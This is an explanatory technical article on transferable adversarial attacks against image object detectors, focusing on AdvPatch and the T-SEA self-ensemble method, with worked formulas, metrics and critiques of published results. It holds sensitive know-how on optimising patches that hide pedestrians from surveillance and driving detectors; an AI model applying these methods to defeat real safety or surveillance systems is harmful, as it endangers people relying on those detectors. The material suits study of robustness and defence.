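# Transferable attacks on object detectors by self-ensembles and attention redistribution

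## How object detectors work and why attacks on them often fail to transfer

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. Neural networks do this in driving systems, video surveillance and medical imaging. An adversarial attack changes the image, or the scene in front of the camera, in a way computed to make the network miss objects, report objects that are not there or label objects wrongly. Computing this change usually requires a detector whose weights the attacker knows, called the surrogate. The detector the attacker wants to defeat, called the target, is often a different model with unknown weights, and an attack that removes every detection on the surrogate may barely affect it. Transferability is the extent to which an attack computed on the surrogate also works on the target.

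Two lines of research try to make attacks built on a single surrogate transfer better. Self-ensemble methods average the attack over altered versions of the images, the detector and the perturbation, instead of over several different detectors. Attention-redistribution methods target the heat maps that show which parts of the image support a detection, trying to weaken them on the object and strengthen them on the background. Both have to cope with considerable differences in how detectors turn an image into boxes.

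### One image through five detectors

Every object detector turns an image into a list of candidates and then cuts the list down. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a candidate as a box (centre, width and height), an objectness score, which is the probability that the box holds any object, and a probability for each class. A confidence threshold removes the weak candidates. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the best-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with those that remain. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An attacker can target the objectness score, the class scores or the box, though several detectors have no separate objectness score.

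Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the version described in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a stack of convolutional layers (the backbone) reduces the photograph to a grid of about 60 by 40 cells. A region proposal network then places nine reference boxes (anchors) at each cell, in three sizes and three shapes. For each of the roughly 20,000 anchors, it predicts an objectness score and a correction to the anchor's position and size. NMS with an IoU threshold of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 proposals. At test time, the best 300 go to the second stage, which assigns each one a class or "background" and refines its box.

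An attacker can therefore lower the objectness of the pedestrian's proposals, so that they never reach the second stage, or lower the class scores they receive there. In an ablation, Ren and colleagues discarded the objectness scores and drew proposals at random. Accuracy fell from 55.1 to 44.6 points with 100 proposals per image, but only from 56.3 to 55.8 with 1,000. Objectness matters more when few proposals get through, so an attack on it probably achieves less against a detector configured to pass many. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists this older design as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

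YOLO predicts boxes directly, without a proposal stage. In *You Only Look Once* (2015), the network divides the image into a grid, and the cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for detecting it. The final score of a box is its confidence multiplied by the class probability. The version most common in the attack literature is *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), which predicts on three grids of different resolutions, with three boxes per cell. For COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 object classes, each box has four coordinates, one objectness score and 80 class scores. An image of 1024 by 1920 pixels yields 120,960 boxes, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). The objectness score is an attacker's obvious target because, where it multiplies every class score, lowering it to near zero removes the box whatever the class scores are.

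SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, *SSD*, 2015) is also a one-stage detector. It applies small prediction filters to several feature maps of decreasing size, so that fine maps detect small objects and coarse maps detect large ones. The input is 300 by 300 or 512 by 512 pixels, and the smaller version produces 8,732 boxes per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). SSD has no separate objectness score. It treats background as one more class, and the probabilities of all classes sum to one. When an attacker lowers the "person" probability to hide the pedestrian, the probability of background or another class must therefore rise. The box disappears if the probability shifts to background, but if it shifts to another class, the detector reports the pedestrian as something else.

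*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduces RetinaNet, which adds a feature pyramid to the backbone. The pyramid is a set of feature maps at five resolutions, with a pathway that carries information from the coarse maps to the finer ones. Nine anchors at every position give about 100,000 candidates. RetinaNet gives each candidate an independent yes-or-no probability for every class. It has no objectness score or background class, so a candidate counts as background when all its class scores are low. An attacker therefore has to lower the class scores a long way, because RetinaNet keeps candidates with a confidence as low as 0.05 before it applies NMS.

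*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced DETR, which uses neither anchors nor NMS. A transformer encoder processes the backbone's features, and a decoder turns a fixed number N of learned vectors, called object queries, into N predictions. Each prediction is a box with either a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one prediction and labels the rest "no object", so a second box on the same pedestrian counts as an error. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains that self-attention between the queries can learn to remove such duplicates. An attacker can lower the class probability of the query that detects the pedestrian, or raise its "no object" probability. The later transformer detector in *NMS Strikes Back* (2022) replaces the one-to-one pairing with a simpler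 assignment by overlap, and the paper reports better accuracy and faster training.

### What the focal loss does

Later comparisons often set "focal-loss detectors", typically RetinaNet, against others, so it is worth being exact about this loss. A one-stage detector may meet a thousand background anchors in training for every anchor on an object. Most are easy, but under the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p, their small contributions add up and swamp the rest. Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Lin and colleagues multiply the loss by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

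FL(p) = −(1 − p)^g log p

With g = 0 the focal loss is cross-entropy again, and they found g = 2 to work best. For an easy example, such as a patch of sky that the network correctly rates as background with p = 0.9, the cross-entropy is 0.105, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01, and the focal loss is 0.00105. For a hard example with p = 0.1, the cross-entropy is 2.30, the factor is 0.81, and the focal loss is 1.87. The hard example outweighs the easy one by about 22 to 1 under cross-entropy and by about 1,770 to 1 under the focal loss. A thousand of these easy anchors contribute 105 under cross-entropy, against 2.30 for the single hard one, but only 1.05 against 1.87 under the focal loss.

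In practice, Lin and colleagues add a constant weight that balances objects against background. With everything else equal, the focal loss raised average precision on COCO from 31.1 to 34.0. In a trained network, they found that changing g made little difference to how the loss was spread over anchors on objects but greatly changed it for background anchors, where most of the loss came from a small fraction of hard cases.

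RetinaNet computes the focal loss only during training, so the loss can affect how well an attack transfers only through the trained weights. The size and direction of that effect can't be worked out from the formula. They have to be measured, preferably on detectors that differ only in their loss. Comparing RetinaNet with YOLOv3 would not isolate the effect, because RetinaNet also has a different backbone and pyramid and lacks an objectness score. Redmon and Farhadi tried the focal loss in YOLOv3 and found that it lowered accuracy by about two points. They guessed that the separate objectness score already handled the problem that the focal loss addresses.

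The focal loss formula does affect an attack directly if the attacker uses RetinaNet as the surrogate and tries to raise its training loss on the true labels. At p = 0.9, the gradient of the focal loss is about 35 times weaker than that of cross-entropy, so the confident detections that the attacker most wants to remove contribute least. The attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a different objective.

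### Kinds of attack

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines white-box attacks as those with access to the target model's architecture and weights, and black-box attacks as those without it. Black-box attacks can be query-based or transfer-based. A query-based attack sends altered images to the target and uses its outputs to adjust them. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) mentions one that performed well against detectors but needed over 30,000 queries, which a model's owner would easily notice. A transfer-based attack is computed without querying the target. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that maximises a loss ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where f is a surrogate model and y is the correct answer, and then gives the altered image to the target. Such attacks often fail to transfer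 because this optimisation does not involve the target.

Attacks also differ in what they may alter. A bounded perturbation changes every pixel of an image, each by no more than a small limit. Chen and colleagues allow a change of up to 16 out of 255 brightness levels. Chow and colleagues report a maximum change of 0.031 for their attack, TOG, which is about 8 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Comparisons of transfer mean little unless the limits match. In Chow and colleagues' tests, another attack, UEA, transferred better than TOG from Faster R-CNN to other detectors, but it changed pixels by up to 0.343, eleven times as much.

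An adversarial patch is a visible region on or near the object, and the attacker may freely change the pixels inside it but none outside. Some patches are only digital edits, such as a 40-by-40-pixel square, while others can be printed and placed in front of a real camera. Painted camouflage applies the same idea to the surface of a three-dimensional object, such as a vehicle, and has to work from many viewing angles. Gu and colleagues describe a related method, by Pestana and others, that optimises the textures of 3D models through neural rendering, which generates images of the model in a way that lets gradients flow back to the texture.

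### How to score an attack

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard accuracy score for detectors, and a stronger attack lowers it more. For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections in the test set by confidence and goes down the list. A detection is correct if it overlaps a true object of that class enough, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes.

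Attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from object counts at one fixed confidence threshold. For attacks that make objects vanish, Chow and colleagues define it as the share of objects detected in the clean images that have no detection covering them in the attacked images. For mislabelling attacks, it is the share that keep their box but get the label the attacker chose.

The two scores can give opposite results. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and the threshold for the ASR is 0.5. On clean images, a detector finds all four, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and no false alarms.

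| Effect of the attack | AP for "person" | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians disappear, two keep their scores | about 0.5 | 50% |
| All four scores fall by half, with no false alarms | 1.0 | 100% |
| All four keep their scores; four false alarms appear at 0.95 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the middle row, the order of the detections has not changed, and mAP depends only on the order within each class, a weakness that Redmon and Farhadi criticized. But a system that acts only on detections scored above 0.5 would miss every pedestrian. In the last row, every pedestrian is still detected, but the four highest-ranked detections are wrong, and precision never rises above one half. If the test set also contained four cars that the attack did not affect, the first row would give an mAP of about 0.75 and an ASR of 25%.

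Published mAP figures also depend on how much a predicted box must overlap the true box to count as correct. YOLOv3 scores 33.0 on the current COCO metric, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, but 57.9 at the single threshold of 0.5. A ten-point drop in one paper is therefore not equivalent to a ten-point drop in another that uses a different version of mAP.

### Why transfer is harder than for classifiers

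An image classifier gives one answer per image, and an attack succeeds when a wrong class scores highest. Early attacks on detectors had a harder task. In 2020, Chen and colleagues wrote that most imperceptible attacks at the time lowered the mAP of unseen detectors by only 5 to 10%, even when the surrogate and target differed only in their backbone. They attributed this to detectors' many outputs and diverse architectures. Their own method, which attacks the relevance maps that detectors share, already did much better.

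The number of outputs matters because several candidate boxes usually cover the pedestrian, and NMS keeps only the one with the highest score. If an attack lowers only that box's score, NMS keeps a neighbour it would otherwise have deleted, so the attack has to lower the score of every candidate that could replace it. Chow and colleagues explain that DAG, an early attack on Faster R-CNN, loosens NMS in the proposal stage to an IoU of 0.9 so that many more proposals remain, and then attacks them all. But the target model has its own anchors at other positions and sizes, so an attack that suppresses every candidate on the surrogate may still miss one on the target.

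Training rules add to the mismatch between detectors. SSD learns to give high scores to all default boxes that overlap an object by more than half, YOLOv3 assigns one box to each object, and DETR penalises duplicates. The number of redundant boxes an attack must suppress therefore probably varies between detector families.

The prediction layers, or heads, also differ. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage and YOLO both predict objectness scores, which an attack can lower directly. SSD, RetinaNet and DETR have no separate objectness score, so the same attack works on them only if its pixel changes also lower class scores. DAG, UEA and another early method, RAP, all need region proposals, so an attacker cannot compute them on a one-stage surrogate. Sharing a backbone does not guarantee transfer either. In tests by Chow and colleagues, TOG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's mAP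 only from 76.1 to 75.8, although both detectors used the VGG16 backbone.

Resizing an image can defeat an attack even when the model stays the same. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels and then resized the images for the same network. RAP reduced mAP to 4.8 at the original size, but mAP recovered to 53.2 at 700 by 700, against 67.9 on clean images. TOG held up much better when they enlarged the images, with an mAP of 6.8 at 700 by 700, but lost most of its effect when they shrank them, with an mAP of 50.2 at 300 by 300. They attribute this loss to fine detail in the perturbation that does not survive downsizing. Since a 300-pixel SSD and a 600-pixel Faster R-CNN process the same photograph at different sizes, an attack must survive resizing as well as the change in architecture to transfer between them.

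### Three meanings of "attention"

If detectors differ in their boxes, heads and resolutions, an attacker might do better to target something that differs less. Chen and colleagues propose targeting the image regions on which a detection depends. For a stop sign, they observed similar maps of these regions in detectors of different designs. Such proposals usually refer to a detector's "attention", a word with at least three uses in this literature.

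In attention redistribution, an attention map is a heat map of how strongly each region of the image supported a chosen output, such as the "person" score of a box. Researchers compute it by tracing that output back through the network, using either gradients or rules that distribute relevance layer by layer. They can do this for any detector, including those without a transformer.

Transformer attention weights are part of the network's computation. In DETR, they determine how much each position or query draws on the others. These weights may not match a heat map traced back from the final score, and an attack that changes one may leave the other largely unchanged.

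Attention can also mean weights within the attack, learned together with the perturbation, that set how strongly it acts in each region. UEA uses a similar "attention weight" in its loss to multiply differences between feature maps, but it calculates the weight from Faster R-CNN's region proposals instead of learning it, and applies it to features instead of the perturbation. Ren and colleagues used the term differently, calling the region proposal network the "attention" of Faster R-CNN because it selects the regions that the second stage classifies.

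## Optimising a patch on a single detector

Self-ensemble attacks on detectors build on a patch method usually called AdvPatch, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé introduced in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019). Earlier patches had targeted stop signs, which all look alike and offer a fixed place for the patch. Thys and colleagues wanted to hide people, who differ in clothing, pose and build, from the detector YOLOv2, so they optimised one patch over many photographs of different people.

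### AdvPatch

YOLOv2 predicts five boxes in each cell of a grid 32 times coarser than the input, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. AdvPatch first runs the detector on clean photographs to find people. It then pastes the current patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box and runs the detector again. Training backpropagates the loss through the whole network but updates only the patch's pixels. The detector supplies the boxes, so the method needs no human annotation, but a person whom YOLOv2 misses in the clean photograph never carries a patch during training.

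Before pasting the patch, AdvPatch randomly rotates it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, adds noise, and varies its brightness and contrast. This already averages the attack over altered versions of the patch, but it is meant to keep the patch effective when printed and photographed rather than to help it transfer to other detectors.

The loss to minimise has three parts:

L = a·L_print + b·L_tv + L_obj

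Thys and colleagues set the weights a and b by experiment. L_print sums the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. L_tv is the total variation, which measures how abruptly colours change across the patch. A pixel that differs by 0.3 from its neighbour below and by 0.4 from its neighbour to the right adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and a uniform area adds nothing. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Each update therefore targets the strongest remaining candidate, and once that score has dropped, the next strongest takes its place. This helps when NMS replaces a suppressed box with its neighbour, but only for YOLOv2's own candidates.

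Thys and colleagues also tried minimising the "person" probability, or its product with objectness, instead of objectness alone. They tested each patch on the INRIA dataset of pedestrian photographs and measured the share of clean detections that remained at a confidence threshold of 0.4. A patch of random noise left 87.1%, the class-probability patch 77.6%, the product patch 39.3% and the objectness patch 26.5%. Lowering the class score tended to make the detector assign the person to another class, and one patch optimised on the product looked like a teddy bear, which is a COCO class. They point out that such a patch transfers less well to detectors trained without that class.

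Even so, they concede that their patches did not transfer well to very different architectures such as Faster R-CNN, and suggest optimising on several architectures at once.

### The loop in T-SEA

In *T-SEA* (short for "transfer-based self-ensemble attack"), Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead try to improve the attack using only one surrogate. They start with a random patch of 300 by 300 pixels and train it on INRIA's 614 training photographs, in batches of eight. For each batch, the surrogate first detects the people in the clean images. The patch is then shrunk and placed at the centre of each detected person, and the surrogate processes the altered images. The loss is the average of the resulting confidence scores, and an optimiser uses its gradient to update the patch. After each pass through the photographs (an epoch), a scheduler decides whether to lower the learning rate, which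 sets the size of the updates. A full run of 1,000 epochs makes about 77,000 updates. They then test the finished patch on the other detectors, using 288 further photographs.

The loss differs from AdvPatch's in two details. Thys and colleagues describe a maximum, while Huang and colleagues write an average and do not specify whether it covers all candidates or only the strongest in each image. Huang and colleagues also drop the printability penalty and keep only total variation. Printability matters less here because almost all their tests are digital.

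### The patch as a trained model

Huang and colleagues justify their method by an analogy with ordinary machine learning. Training a detector means adjusting its weights until it gives the right answers on labelled images, in the hope that it will also do so on new ones. In a patch attack, the patch takes the place of the weights and the detector becomes part of the data, so each training example pairs an image with a detector. A patch that hides people from the surrogate but not from other detectors has overfitted, just as a network does when it memorises its training images.

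The analogy suggests borrowing the usual remedies for overfitting. Huang and colleagues support it with a standard bound from learning theory, which they state for trained models and then carry over to patches:

R ≤ R̂ + √((log c + log(1/σ)) / N)

R̂ is the average loss on the training examples and R is the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. N is the number of training examples, and c measures how many different solutions the optimiser could choose from. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − σ. More examples or fewer possible solutions make the square root smaller, so two of the three self-ensemble steps enlarge N by producing altered images and detectors, and the third reduces c by masking parts of the patch.

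With the paper's settings, the bound gives no useful guarantee. In the simplest version, c is the number of possible patches. A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, each with 256 levels, so log c is about 1.5 million. For N = 614, the square root is about 49, whereas an average confidence score cannot exceed 1. Bringing that term below 1 would take about 1.5 million independent examples. Other measures of complexity, such as covering numbers, treat nearly identical patches as one and would give a smaller c, but Huang and colleagues do not calculate one. Masking parts of the patch during training does not rule out any finished patch, so it leaves the simple count of c unchanged.

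A more basic difficulty is that the bound assumes independent examples, all drawn from the distribution on which the patch will later have to work. The 614 photographs may come close to this for images of pedestrians. For detectors, the sample consists of YOLOv2 alone. Randomly altered copies of YOLOv2 share its training data, its grid, its anchors and nearly all of what it has learned, so a thousand copies are closer to one detector measured a thousand times than to a thousand detectors. For transfer, the bound would need a further term:

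R(all detectors) ≤ R̂ + √((log c + log(1/σ)) / N) + d

Here d is the amount by which the patch's expected loss on detectors in general exceeds its expected loss on variants of YOLOv2. Increasing N does not reduce d, which is the quantity that matters to an attacker who wants the patch to transfer. Altered copies may still help if they stop the patch from relying on peculiarities of YOLOv2, but this is an empirical claim that the bound neither supports nor contradicts.

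The assumption is familiar in the field. *Bootstrap Generalization Ability from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2022), an image classification paper that shares an author with *T-SEA*, begins by observing that real applications often violate it, and aims to solve the resulting shift between training and test data.

### Two changes to the training

Before adding any self-ensemble step, Huang and colleagues change two training settings of AdvPatch and call the result the "enhanced baseline". Neither change requires a second detector or more photographs.

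The first concerns the learning rate. AdvPatch lowers it when the loss stops improving. Huang and colleagues observed that the loss can also level off at a saddle point, a flat stretch from which further progress is possible. The original schedule may then cut the rate so sharply that the patch never gets past it. They wanted a steadier decline, and their 2022 preprint gives this rule: multiply the rate by a fixed factor after epoch t if

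(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) < 0.0001 and (ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) / ℓ_t < 0.0001

where ℓ_t is the mean loss in that epoch. As printed, the rule does not do what they describe. Suppose the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in one epoch, which is excellent progress. The difference is −0.10 and the ratio −0.25, both well below 0.0001, so the learning rate drops. If the loss instead rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the rate stays where it is. With a factor of 0.9, a hundred epochs of falling loss would reduce the rate to about 0.003% of its starting value.

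The most likely explanation is that the absolute-value signs are missing. Chen, Shao and colleagues use a rule of almost the same form, with two thresholds, but their rule compares absolute differences, so it lowers the rate only when the loss has barely changed. In the example, it would leave the rate unchanged in both cases, but would lower it if the loss went from 0.40000 to 0.39998. *T-SEA* does not cite this rule, so the only evidence for a link is the shared author and the similar form. Even the corrected version lowers the rate at a saddle point, where the loss is flat, so it can be gentler than the original only if each reduction is small.

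The second change shrinks the patch during training. Huang and colleagues reduce the patch scale, which is the ratio of the patch's length to that of the person's box, from 0.2 to 0.15. This cuts the patch's area by about 44%. They argue that small local patterns lose their detail when the patch shrinks, while patterns that span the whole patch survive. Training at a smaller size should therefore favour the larger patterns. This fits the resizing tests of Chow and colleagues, in which a perturbation lost most of its effect when the image shrank.

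*T-SEA* also contradicts itself about patch scale. Huang and colleagues write in the text that the modified scale lowers the test mAP faster and further, and both their description of the method and their list of settings make the modified scale the smaller one. But their caption for the figure that plots these results attributes the faster, deeper drop to a large patch scale. The caption is probably wrong, because the other three passages agree. Anyone repeating the experiment should still test both sizes.

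### How much of the gain comes from tuning

Huang and colleagues use YOLOv2 as the surrogate and compare AdvPatch, the enhanced baseline and the full method on seven other detectors. The comparison also includes two earlier methods, NPAP and AdvCloak. NPAP, by Hu and others, produces natural-looking patches. AdvCloak comes from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, in which Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) trained patterns to suppress objectness scores on single detectors and on ensembles, and measured how well the patterns transferred between detectors, datasets and object classes. Plain grey, plain white and random-noise patches serve as controls. All patches cover the same area.

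The scores are mAP, measured against each detector's own predictions on the clean images rather than human labels. Every detector therefore starts at 100, and the scores are not comparable with mAP based on human labels. The table shows four of the seven targets and the mean over all seven. The means for the controls are calculated from the published scores.

| Patch | YOLOv2 (surrogate) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mean of seven targets |
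|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.67 | 75.80 | 81.79 | 63.41 | 72.90 | 75.74 |
| Grey | 67.75 | 76.22 | 81.86 | 61.75 | 72.05 | 74.95 |
| White | 68.52 | 74.89 | 80.09 | 60.35 | 69.41 | 73.68 |
| NPAP | 38.03 | 56.85 | 66.85 | 56.60 | 56.66 | 61.45 |
| AdvCloak | 33.74 | 54.77 | 68.05 | 55.19 | 60.82 | 59.42 |
| AdvPatch | 5.66 | 40.26 | 43.38 | 39.27 | 41.28 | 36.46 |
| Enhanced baseline | 3.61 | 15.32 | 9.77 | 29.73 | 23.82 | 16.59 |
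| Full T-SEA | 1.73 | 4.48 | 6.91 | 16.38 | 20.55 | 9.16 |

The controls matter because covering part of a person already makes detection harder. A plain white square lowers the mean by about 26 points and the Faster R-CNN score by almost 40. AdvPatch lowers the Faster R-CNN score by nearly 61 points from the clean score, to 39.27, but that is only 21 points more than the white square does. This agrees with Thys and colleagues, who acknowledged that their patches transferred poorly to this detector.

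NPAP and AdvCloak do little better than the controls on Faster R-CNN. Even the surrogate still scores above 30 under these two attacks, compared with 5.66 under AdvPatch. Their weak results on other detectors may therefore be due more to weak patches at this size than to poor transfer. NPAP also keeps its patches natural-looking, which limits their strength.

The mean over the seven targets falls by 27.30 points from AdvPatch to full T-SEA. The two changes to the training account for 19.87 of those points, or about 73%, and the three self-ensemble steps for the other 7.43. Most of the improvement thus comes from training the same attack better. Huang and colleagues' theory does little to explain this part of the gain, since a different learning-rate schedule changes neither N nor c. The smaller patch scale might count as a reduction in complexity, because fewer of the patch's pixels survive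 the shrinking, but the table has only a combined score for the two changes.

Huang and colleagues added the self-ensemble steps after the tuning, when there was less left to gain, so tuning's 73% share of the reduction might have been smaller in the reverse order. The contributions are closer in proportional terms: tuning lowered the mean by 54%, and the self-ensemble steps then lowered what remained by 45%. The table gives one score for each patch and detector, with no spread over repeated runs.

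Tuning's share of the gain also varies between targets. It is 92% on YOLOv5 and 84% on SSD, but only 42% on Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector in the test. The self-ensemble steps lowered the score on Faster R-CNN by 13 points, more than on any other target. Five of the seven targets are versions of YOLO, like the surrogate, so the mean mostly reflects transfer to related detectors. Full T-SEA averages 5.4 over those five, against 18.5 over Faster R-CNN and SSD.

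Huang and colleagues also report results with each of the other seven detectors as the surrogate, but they compare the full method directly with AdvPatch, so those gains include the effect of the tuning. Their test of the individual self-ensemble steps, with YOLOv5 as the surrogate, does not clearly isolate that effect either. Its starting row is labelled as the enhanced baseline, but the scores, 13.39 on the surrogate and a mean of 48.25 on the targets, are exactly those they give elsewhere for plain AdvPatch on YOLOv5. Either the label or the numbers must be wrong, unless the tuning made no difference on that surrogate.

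## Self-ensemble by varying the images, the detector and the patch

T-SEA's three self-ensemble steps randomly change the photographs, the surrogate and the patch during training. Earlier attacks on image classifiers used similar methods. Those attacks build up a bounded perturbation over a few steps, often ten. At each step, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the classifier's loss (the gradient) and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Part of this gradient reflects quirks of the surrogate at that exact image. Gradients computed on several altered versions of the image share fewer of these quirks, so a perturbation based on their average is more likely to mislead another model.

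### Averaging over altered images

The diverse input method, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. It computes one gradient per step, so the averaging happens across steps. The paper's hypothesis is that networks trained on the same images have similar boundaries between classes. A perturbation that works only on one exact image may push it just past the surrogate's boundary but not past another network's. One that still works after small transformations has to push the image further into the wrong region, where other networks are more likely to misclassify it too.

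*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) averages the gradient over copies of the image shifted by a few pixels. A grid of 15 by 15 shifts would need 225 gradients at every step. The method instead assumes that the gradient shifts with the image and otherwise hardly changes, so it can compute a single gradient and blur it with a fixed kernel. In one dimension, averaging over no shift and shifts of one pixel to the left and right turns a gradient of (0, 0, 9, 0, 0) into (0, 3, 3, 3, 0).

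The scale-invariant method, from *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses darker copies of the image:

g = (1/m) Σ ∇ₓ J(x / 2^i, y), summed over i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

Here x is the current image, y its correct label, J the classifier's loss and m the number of copies. "Scale" refers to pixel values, not size, so a pixel of 200 becomes 100, 50 and 25 in the next three copies. The method depends on the observation that a classifier's loss stays about the same on the darker copies. Using each copy is then like giving the same image to a slightly different model, which the paper calls "model augmentation". Its authors do not know why the property holds and suspect batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. The loss must still vary somewhat between copies, because if it were exactly the same on every copy, all the gradients in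 the sum would be equal and averaging them would change nothing.

The best-known results for these methods come from attacks that also computed their perturbations on several surrogate networks. The diverse input paper reports an average success rate of 73.0% against defences from a 2017 competition, and the translation-invariant paper reports 82% against eight defences. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, tested the methods with single surrogates, on 1,000 images and with perturbations limited to 16 out of 255 levels. With the convolutional network ResNet-18 as the surrogate, diverse input fooled DenseNet-121 on 90.4% of images and ResNet-101 on 61.7%, but the transformer ViT-B on only 30.4%. The scale-invariant method fooled the same three networks on 90.5%, 59.6% and 24.6% of images.

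Liu and colleagues link the weak results on other architectures to heat maps. Neither method moved ResNet-18's heat map far from the regions it already covered, while other networks relied on different parts of the object. Their own method aims to spread the map over more of the object. It cuts the image into four blocks, rescales each block at random, rotates two of them, and averages the gradients from 20 images transformed this way.

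### Varying the photographs

Huang and colleagues call their first step constrained data augmentation. It crops each photograph slightly and resizes it, makes small changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotates it by a small angle, and sometimes mirrors it. This step comes before the surrogate detects people and before the patch is applied.

T-SEA transforms the photograph before pasting the patch, whereas diverse input transforms the perturbation together with the image. Rotating or mirroring the photograph therefore changes the pedestrian and the street but not the patch. Cropping affects the patch indirectly, because a closer crop makes the pedestrian larger and the patch grows with the pedestrian's box. Any other variation in the patch has to come from the pasting step, while the augmentation mainly supplies more people and scenes.

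Huang and colleagues keep the changes small to avoid unnatural images. Their argument from learning theory requires this, because extra examples help only if they come from the same distribution as the images on which the patch will be used. In an upside-down photograph, for example, the surrogate might detect no people, leaving nowhere to put a patch. If it did detect them, training would fit the patch to views of people that almost never occur in practice.

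### Varying the detector

The second step uses ShakeDrop, which *ShakeDrop Regularization for Deep Residual Learning* (2018) introduced to reduce overfitting in ResNet and related networks. These networks consist of residual blocks. An ordinary residual block takes an input z, passes it through a few layers that compute F(z), and adds the result to the input, so its output is z + F(z). Huang and colleagues multiply the computed part by a random factor:

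output = z + (b + a − ab) F(z)

The value of b is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If b = 1, the factor is 1 + a − a = 1 and the block works normally. If b = 0, the factor is a. For an input of 1.0 and a computed part of 0.4, the normal output is 1.4. With b = 0, the output is 1.1 for a = 0.25 and 1.7 for a = 1.75. The block passes its input on unchanged when a = 0 and adds the computed part twice when a = 2.

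The factor has a mean of 1 in both cases, so its overall mean is also 1. Its variance is zero when b = 1. When b = 0, it is that of a uniform distribution of width 2, which is 2²/12 = 1/3. Since the two cases have the same mean, the overall variance is the average of the two:

½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = 1/6

This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.41. For a given input, a block's expected output is its normal one, so the random variants scatter around the original surrogate, though they can scatter widely over a whole detector. YOLOv3's backbone has 23 residual blocks. If each block draws its own b, all 23 work normally in only about one pass in 8.4 million, so once the randomization is switched on, the patch is almost never trained against the unaltered detector.

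ShakeDrop was designed for use during training, when a network's weights can adapt to the disturbance. The surrogate in T-SEA has fixed weights and was not trained with doubled or missing blocks. Some variants may therefore miss people even without a patch, and a photograph in which the altered detector already misses everyone provides little signal for optimising the patch.

Training the patch also requires a backward pass, which computes how a change in each pixel would change the loss. Backpropagation normally reuses the factor from the forward pass. Huang and colleagues keep the same a but draw a second value, g, in place of b:

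∂E/∂z = ∂E/∂output × (1 + (g + a − ag) ∂F/∂z)

E is the loss, and g has the same distribution as b. For a = 1.6, there are four equally likely combinations:

| b (forward) | g (backward) | Factor in the forward pass | Factor in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 |

Half the time, a block's gradient therefore does not match the computation that produced the loss. Because both passes share a, the two factors still have a correlation of one half. Huang and colleagues give no separate reason for the second draw. It probably adds noise to each update, which keeps the patch from fitting any one variant of the surrogate too closely. They do not compare it with a version that reuses b, so its contribution is unknown.

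*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) describes an earlier, similar method for classifiers. It creates many variants of one network, either by inserting dropout throughout the network, which sets random signals to zero, or by multiplying the skip connections by random factors. A skip connection carries z around the layers of a block, and T-SEA does not change it.

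*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) measured the effect of random skip connections on attacks crafted on ResNet-50 to produce a specific wrong label. Adding them to a baseline that already used diverse input and translation averaging raised the success rate from 74.9% to 85.9% on DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 80.7% on VGG-16 and from 10.9% to 24.9% on Inception-v3. Varying the model therefore helped even when the attack already varied the image, although three quarters of the attacks on Inception-v3 still failed.

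### Hiding part of the patch

Cutout, the third step, covers part of the patch during training. With probability 0.9, Huang and colleagues pick a random point inside the patch and paint a uniform mid-grey square centred on it. The side of the square is 0.4 times that of the "input image", which could mean the patch or the detector's input, since cutout comes before the patch is attached. If it means the patch, the square on a 300 by 300 pixel patch is 120 pixels wide and hides at most 16% of it. If it means the detector's 416 by 416 pixel input, the square could hide about 31% of the patch.

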